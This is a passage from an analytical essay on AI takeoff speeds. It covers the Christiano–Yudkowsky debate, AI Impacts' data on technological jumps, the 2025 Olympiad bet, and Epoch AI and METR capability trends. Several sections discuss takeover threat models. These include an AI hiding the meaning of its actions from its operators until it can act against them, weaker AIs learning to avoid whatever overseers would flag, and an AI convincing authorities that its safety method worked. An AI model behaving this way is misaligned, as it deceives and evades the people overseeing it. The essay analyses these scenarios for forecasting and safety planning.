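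One objection to the claim about human developers is that researchers overlook simple ideas too, as the field of AI did when it dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critical book *Perceptrons*. Another is that a training process now determines most of the details of an AI system, and developers may be unable to specify exactly which abilities they want. They might instead train the system on tasks they can measure and hope that broader abilities follow, which would resemble how evolution worked. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* concludes that Christiano's answer is plausible but far from fully convincing.

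Another reader pressed him on differences among humans. John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as an average person's, but he was far better at mathematics and technology. Christiano thought his answer still applied but was a bit weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

### The AI Impacts review

Christiano asked for a better account of why people expect a fast takeoff. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) collects eleven arguments for a jump, with replies and notes on what evidence would strengthen each one. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Chess programs, for example, gained a bit more than five years' worth of progress at once in 2007.

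Jumps of more than about ten years of progress appear to be rare. When AI Impacts wrote the review, it had not finished looking, but it had verified around five, including nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. It considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. The count excludes the trivial jump from zero to one that occurs whenever somebody makes the first example of something, such as a new model of scooter. Because large jumps appear so rare, anyone who expects one near AGI needs a reason why AGI differs from other technologies.

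One proposed reason to expect a sudden jump in AI progress is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. Another proposed reason is that software is easy to copy, so one AGI could become millions overnight. But the same is true of other software, such as audio players. When a company releases a better audio player, each copy replaces a slightly worse one, and the same would happen with AGI if slightly worse AI already ran on most computers. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts does not see how it could create one.

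A stronger argument is that smooth progress in a technology can suddenly change what people can do with it. Boats improve a little at a time until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts answers by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns reach only 100 metres a second, manufacturers will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more on a gun that crosses the threshold. Bullet speed may jump when they succeed, but the buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons are a possible example, because explosive power per kilogram leapt but cost-effectiveness may not have.

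AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theory. The theory also works only if developers know roughly where the threshold is. If they cross it by accident, nobody will have spent the extra money beforehand, and the gain in value will be a surprise.

Another argument for sudden jumps is that AI skills develop unevenly. By the time a self-driving car is good enough at everything to replace a driver, it may be far better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could then improve suddenly. People can usually avoid such jumps by combining a partial technology with human skill, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But this doesn't work for every skill, because a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that steers badly. AI Impacts still considers the argument answered, because one kind of process often replaces another, yet large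 jumps are rare.

On the intelligence explosion, AI Impacts and Christiano give different replies. AI Impacts observes that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough or far enough to dominate everything else. Christiano expects this one to do so. His essay says only that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. In 2021 he imagined AI that doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research. It might take another six months to double it again, he said, then three months, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the series is

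6 + 3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 12 months

This is the calculation from Yudkowsky's 1998 illustration, but with a shorter first step. Christiano's "before" could therefore mean only a few months before, which would leave people little time to learn from the mediocre system.

AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments compelling but treated the question as open. Grace thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had considered the subject assigned a substantial probability to a sudden takeoff by one group.

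### Which of the five steps Christiano accepts

Christiano accepts step 1, that capability rises without large jumps, but only for qualities that people are trying to improve. He says that other features of a technology change rapidly all the time. A planner may care about some of these features, such as whether an AI system hides its mistakes from users, and his argument does not show that they will change smoothly.

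He also accepts step 2, since he mainly argues in his essay that weaker systems will change the world first. He adds that people will have some time to try different approaches to safety on those systems. For step 3, he says policymakers will have time to understand AI and respond to it. But he expects the process to take only a few years while the world changes very quickly, and warns that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

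Christiano does not assert steps 4 and 5, and his description of the world fits them badly. He expects AGI to arrive when everything is already "going crazy" and happening "incomprehensibly quickly". In 2021 he gave examples of what he meant by things getting crazy, including Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, huge increases in chip manufacturing, and speculators putting a significant fraction of world output into AI. The world after AGI would then develop from the institutions that emerged from this period, which may not resemble those of 2018. Someone planning in 2018 would have to forecast several years of growth at 19% or more before forecasting AGI, and Christiano says very little about those years.

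He still recommends preparing, and a person can prepare without knowing what the world will look like. One commenter in the forum discussion of his essay pointed out that some safety plans work only in a slow takeoff and others only in a fast one. The commenter had more confidence in a plan that works across several simple scenarios, because the real takeoff would be messier than any of them. Vinge gave similar advice to his audience of computer specialists in 2005.

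### Kokotajlo's objection to measuring by output

Christiano defines takeoff by growth in world output. Kokotajlo objects that this growth may come too late as a sign of takeoff. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This would probably be an extended period, though he calls it a day for convenience. Advances in AI cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different abilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities and delays are similar.

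Kokotajlo gives several ways in which growth could come second. AI may have to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs to speed up the whole economy, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might become the power behind a political faction. Companies also need years to design products and build factories, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful goals might not even need a conquest if it could convince those in power that its developers' safety method had worked. Rival states might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that much of it would never be for sale.

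Output is also an awkward measure because it depends on what people buy. Suppose AI makes half of a typical basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the price of the rest unchanged. The basket now costs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old price, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys almost exactly twice as much. The second world has far more powerful technology than the first but only about a tenth more output.

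Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo pointed to the European empires, which directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, although world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850. Kokotajlo thought it was clear by 1700 which part of the world would dominate, and that the rest could do little to change it. If AI follows the same pattern, the equivalent of the European conquests will come before growth speeds up.

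Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even 0.14% was very fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual rough estimate is that it increased 50-fold. A careful observer could therefore have noticed the change before the conquests were complete.

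Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought but kept his main claim. Christiano's translation of the history into modern terms is compatible with that claim. In it, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and the world becomes clearly crazy during the 7-year doubling. Christiano said that this wouldn't surprise him, and that he wasn't sure he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Growth would average about 5% a year in the first doubling and about 10% in the second, well short of the 19% needed for the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition. People who waited for a four-year doubling before acting would miss the early part of the upheaval.

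Christiano and Kokotajlo continued to disagree about how long AI takes to affect the economy. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Output would then accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not change his view much. He prefers to judge a takeoff by other signs, such as whether smaller accidents give warning, how many people take the risk seriously, and whether power is spread among several groups.

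## The hard-takeoff reply of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky read Christiano's essay and posted his objections in a chat channel as he read. Christiano joined him that evening to argue the point, and they published the transcript that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky had already defended hard takeoff in 2008 against Hanson, who expected AI to change the world over decades, much as the Industrial Revolution had.

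Yudkowsky said he did not believe in the fast takeoff Christiano had described, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. He expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", because somebody had built a superintelligence and failed to give it safe goals. On that view, statistics on output would give no warning.

### Precursors and their effects

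Yudkowsky accepted that something slightly worse usually exists before a breakthrough, but he denied that such precursors have nearly the same effect on the world. The first nuclear pile, at the University of Chicago, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower.

He thought Christiano's argument conflated a system's technology, ability and impact. An AI with 19 of the 20 key ideas need not have 95% of the ability, and one with 95% of the ability might not have even a tenth of the impact. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the environment. He added that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10% as many transactions.

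Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much technology the precursor would share, but he claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing. If an AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then some AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached superintelligence first. He also thought that if a world-ending machine could appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should appear suddenly too.

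Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a small technical advance that broke the trend in Go. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led, and that this one was equal to a few years of progress. He did not expect a similar jump near AGI because he thought people would have invested trillions of dollars by then.

Yudkowsky answered that a field can attract heavy investment and still neglect some approaches. Many people were spending money on vehicles when the Wright brothers built their airplane, and companies were investing billions in software when about 15 people built AlphaGo. AGI might likewise begin as a strange prototype outside the main work of a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano's view seemed to him to require that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent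 $100 million on it. He called this a world without "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for truths that people could discover but few yet know.

Christiano thought such a corner unlikely in AI, because a technique that helped with general problem solving would also help with everything else people were doing with machine learning. That is a claim about how AI works, and the history of other inventions can't establish it. Rob Bensinger pressed this point in a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said it is simply a fact about the physical world whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a human scientist without enormous computing power. The history of other inventions can still be evidence of how rarely people find something like that in a field where many are looking.

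The example of chimpanzees raises the same difficulty. Christiano had replied in his essay that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers would be. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed what kinds of design are possible. Evolution selected human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could eventually build nuclear power stations, so he concluded that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can bring many abilities at once. He conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, might pass through more intermediate stages than evolution did.

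The chimpanzee example is good evidence that a widely general design exists, but much weaker evidence about whether developers will first find something less general that is useful enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky allowed that they might, and that such systems might "hang around for a few years".

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky also argued that steady improvement in an AI can cause a sudden change in events because the world around it has thresholds. Suppose an AI wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what its actions mean. It expects to be caught, so it does nothing. An improvement of a few percentage points may then make it certain that it can hide everything, at which point it acts.

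An AI's operators can have thresholds too. Yudkowsky expected that if their AI could design dangerous nanotechnology, but not well enough for them to prevent the world from ending, they would keep quiet and wait, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention.

Christiano asked for precedents in which a powerful prototype went straight from doing nothing to doing something important. Yudkowsky suggested an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but said it does not happen to the best systems in a field, whose builders have already used the easy improvements.

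This is a good answer to the training technique example, but it does not cover concealment, which developers are not trying to improve. However, Yudkowsky's scenario requires the AI to judge its own chances well. An AI that overestimated its skill at concealment would act too soon and get caught, which would warn people.

Yudkowsky doubted that people would make good use of early warnings. He expected a weaker AI to learn to avoid whatever its operators would recognise as bad, and the operators to congratulate themselves on its good behaviour. In that case, weaker systems would show what stronger ones will do, as step 2 of the gradualist argument requires, but people would draw the wrong conclusion. Even if the operators understood the danger and stopped, he thought they would fail to align the AI and somebody else would press ahead.

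Thresholds also make it harder to predict new abilities from trends. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower score is better. In the discussion that the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, one commenter noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew which points on the trend corresponded to important new abilities. He wrote that people could have predicted those abilities if they had watched the same process on a few other planets.

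Christiano thought this objection was "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast jobs done by AI, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark in use, and he thought Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he preferred one. This is a fair demand, and such forecasts would be very useful to a planner. But the planner may most want to know when AI will be able to do something nobody can yet measure, such as invent a superweapon, and a smooth trend in revenue does not show when that will happen.

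### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky considered self-improvement unlike anything in human experience, because people can't read their own source code, copy themselves, or run experiments on the copies. He argued that once somebody has a working artificial mind, they could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, and it might run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have more effective brainpower than went into designing it.

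Christiano's essay had answered that an AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before one which is great at it. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. Starting from one neutron, the number after *n* generations is

*k*^*n*

After 10,000 generations, the number has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 if *k* is 0.999, and risen by about the same factor if *k* is 1.001. This change of 0.002 in *k* therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes.

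Alexander wasn't convinced by the comparison. Neutrons disappear, but an AI keeps its improvements, so any system that can continue to improve itself will eventually make significant progress. The question is whether each breakthrough takes less time than the last, because the AI has become more capable, or more time, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

This version has a threshold as well. If the first breakthrough takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number would fit into ten years. If each takes 10% more time, progress keeps slowing down. Yet the first five breakthroughs take about four years in the first case and about six in the second. A tiny difference matters so quickly in a nuclear pile because neutron generations can last a thousandth of a second or less. For AI, the warning people get depends on how long a round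 of improvement takes when the AI begins to do most of the work.

Christiano made the same point by asking why AI would overtake human researchers only once it doubled its ability every ten seconds, rather than as soon as it doubled every year, roughly as fast as they do. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how anyone would measure the real speed of AI progress, or at what point in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He thought AI might go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in a month, or possibly an hour.

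Alexander also describes an older argument by Yudkowsky against Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected transistor density to keep doubling every 18 months even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected that this period reflects how fast human engineers work, and that minds running a million times faster would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds. Alexander accepts the principle but notes that other inputs would then limit the speed of progress, presumably including the time it takes to build and test things.

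Alexander found Christiano more persuasive on what happens before that. People and AI can share the work of research, so the human labour needed for each breakthrough can fall gradually towards zero, and removing the last small amount makes little difference. He thought Yudkowsky had to assume that better AI adds almost nothing to research until it suddenly does everything, and had given no specific evidence for this.

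### Output, regulation and Covid

Yudkowsky gave regulation as a further reason to expect world output to stay on trend. He said companies could already design a vaccine in a day and spent most of the remaining time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that cut the design time to an hour would hardly help patients. Self-driving cars would need government approval, and AIs that could build houses would face the rules that already stop people from building them. He thought an AI would have to be powerful enough to get around governments before it could change the economy much, and an AI that powerful could end the world.

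Christiano did not believe the whole world would be so obstructive. He saw room for improvement in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and thought some countries would be willing to build them. He added that Google and a few similar companies might grow to 10% or 20% of the American economy, so AI could have a large effect without many organisations adopting it.

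Christiano proposed testing whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he considered very likely. Yudkowsky did not rule this out, but he agreed that it would look much more like Christiano's forecast if AI was clearly the cause. He came closest to ruling something out when Christiano described trillions of dollars flowing into AI research, with revenues probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said that sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. They did not bet on it.

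Even with a gradual takeoff, Yudkowsky doubted that institutions would do what planners hoped. Christiano's essay had said that everyone would probably already be "freaking out" by the time AI became incredibly powerful. Yudkowsky asked whether they would freak out the way they had over Covid. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, yet governments let the American drug regulator keep its leisurely pace, and once rich countries had most of the vaccine they needed, nobody hurried to build more factories. He accused Christiano of expecting the public to react like people in his own circle.

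Christiano did not reply to the Covid example in the conversation. Yudkowsky said, correctly, that it was not an argument about the speed of takeoff, but it directly challenges step 3, the claim that institutions will have time to respond. Governments did respond to Covid, authorising the first vaccines in less than a year. The example therefore shows only that having time to respond does not ensure the response a planner wants, not that institutions will fail.

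Yudkowsky made a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that if someone had flown a small plane into a building a year earlier and killed 100 people, the world would have responded less than a tenth as strongly. Warnings can become steadily more serious while governments do very little, until one event greatly changes what they are willing to do.

### The Olympiad wager

The two men found it hard to agree on a bet because Christiano expected gradual growth and Yudkowsky expected much the same until shortly before the end. As Alexander put it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students with six problems and a perfect score of 42 points.

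Yudkowsky later stressed that he had first named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included world output doubling over four years before the end of the world, and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the world ended, while a bet on the Olympiad would be settled by 2025.

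In his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano summarised the event as "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold", under the time limits of an existing competition for AI, in any year from 2022 to 2025. He gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" and then, after learning that the competition also required builders to publish their AI's code, restated his forecast as a greater than 16% "probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano separately gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the "single hardest problem", which would usually be problem 6 unless the problems' subjects suggested that problem 3 was harder.

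Both men therefore thought that a gold medal was unlikely. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

of credit relative to Christiano, meaning that someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it did not happen, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about an eighth of a bit. He later withdrew this as advice on whom to trust, because neither of them had studied the question carefully.

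In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an AI that scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, by solving the first five problems. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the president of the Olympiad confirmed Google's score, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company. Google's system had scored 28 points the year before, when it took longer than the contest allows. Neither AI solved problem 6, so the event to which Christiano had given a 4% probability did not happen.

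Before the contest, Christiano listed his terms for conceding in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where traders then put the chance at 45%. He required a credible announcement, fully correct solutions without partial credit, and no more than four and a half hours for each day's problems. According to an unsigned comment under his 2022 post, the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

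People disagreed about how much the medals showed. Alexander Wei, who led the work at OpenAI, emphasised that its system was a general language model that had used no tools. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result said little about progress, because AI could already solve problems as hard as the five that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had done. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants when companies choose their own conditions. He noted that a team that might miss bronze could reliably win gold if, for example, its six students had several days or submitted only the best answer among them.

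Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the pace of AI depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual scaling. He planned a smaller change if the AI could not solve the hardest problems, and it could not. He had also written that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because there had been little investment in proving theorems.

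That reservation seems right. The AIs reached gold sooner than Christiano expected, but a silver-level result had come a year earlier, and he had always thought a lesser medal was more likely. The bet is therefore better evidence about how fast AI improved at mathematics than about whether it improved in jumps. After the result, one reader commented that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

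### What a sudden takeoff hides

A hard takeoff would seem to leave Vinge's horizon where he put it, since nobody could learn from earlier systems what was coming. Yudkowsky's forecasts complicate this. He would not have been very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, had stagnated for five years or improved enormously in two, but he was confident that humanity would die. He explained that his more confident statements were about what happens after AI begins to "rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides".

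Yudkowsky's uncertainty was mostly about what would happen before takeoff, whereas the uncertainty in Vinge's essay is about what comes after. Yudkowsky could not say who would build the first dangerous AI or what it would be like, but he thought he knew what the outcome would be.

His forecast of the outcome does not depend on takeoff speed either. He imagined a group using a persuasive language model to win over voters and politicians to open borders and more housing, so that world output doubled over four years before anyone built AGI. He concluded that "everyone still dies", because he believes nobody will manage to align a sufficiently powerful AI. A sudden takeoff makes failure more likely by removing the chance to practise on weaker systems, but someone who thought alignment was easy could expect a sudden takeoff to end well.

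The chess beginner who predicts that the grandmaster will win can rely on the results of many earlier games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky has to rely on reasoning about what one would want and be able to do. Christiano complained that a view that allows almost any sequence of events before the end deserves no credit when those events surprise other people. The forecast could still be true, but people who don't accept Yudkowsky's reasoning have little reason to share his confidence.

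A forecast of human extinction is also a forecast of what the future will lack. Someone who accepts it still knows almost nothing about what the AI will build or whether it will have anything like a society, so Vinge's problem of predicting strange minds remains.

A hard takeoff would make the period before it easier to foresee. If output stays on trend and governments go on much as before, the last year before takeoff will look fairly familiar, and people can plan for it using institutions they already understand. Alexander quotes a commenter, Raemon, who thought a smooth takeoff might be more frightening in this respect, because the strategic landscape could change while somebody was still carrying out a plan. Those who expect a hard takeoff have to prepare everything in advance, without trial and error, but they can expect conditions to stay fairly stable while they prepare.

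## Whether progress has been continuous

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mainly from individual inventions, such as the first nuclear pile and the Wright brothers' airplane. Larger records now exist for testing step 1, the claim that capability rises without large jumps. Some cover technologies as old as the pyramids, and others cover AI.

### Jumps in earlier technologies

The broadest study of past technologies is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, some by asking on Facebook and Quora. They then looked for measures of progress, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and for historical data on them. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

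AI Impacts measured jumps in years of earlier progress, as in the 2018 review. For each new data point, a researcher decided how fast the technology had been improving until then, usually assuming that it grew by either a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took five years, so the jump is 95 years.

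AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend, because a surprising data point is weak evidence of a jump when the earlier data are sparse or noisy. It found 88 substantial jumps across 20 of the 38 trends, but most were not robust. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

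Nuclear weapons caused the best-known jump in technological progress. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the eleven or so doublings from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, working from the dated records, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If power had instead grown linearly, by 1.5 times the power of TNT every thousand years, the same jump would have taken about three million years.

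Whether a technology appears to have jumped can depend on which curve is fitted to earlier progress. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships and finds it about 400 years ahead of its time, if ships grow by a constant amount or a constant percentage each year. But the warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads for infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola fitted past growth best but predicted later growth badly, since by many measures nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

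The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can cause a jump. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a weapon across the ocean. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' Flyer had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If the Flyer could have flown the distance of about 1,600 miles, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count. Planes lacked the range until 1919, so sixteen years of gradual gains in speed entered the transatlantic record at once.

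People could have predicted some of these jumps. Grace makes this point about the first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it can cross an ocean only if it reaches thousands of miles an hour. Rockets were improving faster than planes, so anyone watching both trends could have forecast that weapons would suddenly cross the Atlantic much faster. A planner can therefore cope with some failures of step 1, as long as somebody is tracking the right underlying quantity.

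The study doesn't measure how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. It did not attempt a random sample, partly because good data are rare. The researchers also covered some trends for only short periods, and may have missed jumps outside them. Grace expected more checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

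The number of jumps also depends heavily on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Christiano claimed smoothness only for qualities that people are trying to improve, and this result fits his claim, although Grace leaves open whether more effort makes jumps rarer. The study included just two trends in AI, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

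Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new ceramic produced a 140-year jump, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but AI progress has since followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

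### Earlier doublings of the world economy

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies Christiano's test for a slow takeoff to history. The test is whether the economy, each time it doubled in *n* years, had already doubled in 4*n* years or fewer.

AI Impacts found two exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming began, and had probably never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. The second exception is based on a rough calculation. Towards the end of the period before 10,000 BC, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion. At that pace, the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken 45,000 years.

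The centuries after 1300 came close to being a third. Output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen, so part of the growth after 1300 was recovery. The Industrial Revolution passed the test because a somewhat slower doubling came before each faster one.

Christiano's rule has held without exception for five thousand years, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the economy has rarely changed its whole mode of growth in that time. If the relevant cases are the shifts to farming and industry, farming broke the rule, though the data for it are very poor. I think the history makes a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense somewhat more likely, but it doesn't justify confidence.

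### AI's measured progress

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, introduced its Capabilities Index in 2025 because the best systems were scoring nearly 100% on individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, which made it hard to tell which system was better. The index combines at least four scores for each system, drawn from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Its units are arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two systems is meaningful.

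| Record holder | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rate for earlier models at 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated the rates at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. By either set of figures, the pace roughly doubled.

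The steps since then have been small. Between o1 and Claude Fable 5, no new record holder beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about three months of progress. Epoch AI's line, fitted to record holders up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model's score as 166. This is a fair success for step 1, though Epoch AI's scores can shift by a few points when it recalculates the index.

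The break in 2024 was a jump as well as a change of pace. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's line for the older kind of model is at about 132.6, and its line for reasoning models starts at 137.3. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would ignore this jump because it counts only those equal to at least ten years of progress.

That cut-off suits bridges and explosives better than it suits AI. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 points apart. If a company had released Claude Fable 5 the day after GPT-4, the jump would have equalled about six years of progress at the old rate, and AI Impacts would still not have counted it as a discontinuity. But governments would have had to absorb overnight the progress that actually took three years. Step 3 depends on how a jump compares with the time institutions need to respond, whatever the technology's usual pace.

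The change of pace caused larger forecasting errors than the jump did. The trend line for the older models, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, but the actual record was 162. That gap equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate. The record never made a dramatic leap, so even a continuous takeoff can surprise people who extrapolate from past progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests how general the change was. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checks how well each curve predicted the following six months. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Other curves that bend upwards also did well on individual measures, so the data don't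 show whether AI has settled at a new steady pace or is still speeding up.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Progress in diplomacy or management may have sped up much less.

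One of the three accelerating measures comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then works out the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

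The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. In the January update it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In two years, a length of one hour would grow to about 13 hours at the slowest of these rates and about 295 hours, or more than seven working weeks, at the fastest. A planner who knows only that the trend is smooth doesn't know which of these to prepare for.

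With its present tasks, METR can no longer settle whether progress has been continuous. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It now can't measure performance well on the longest tasks, which matter most for automating research.

### Scores that leapt

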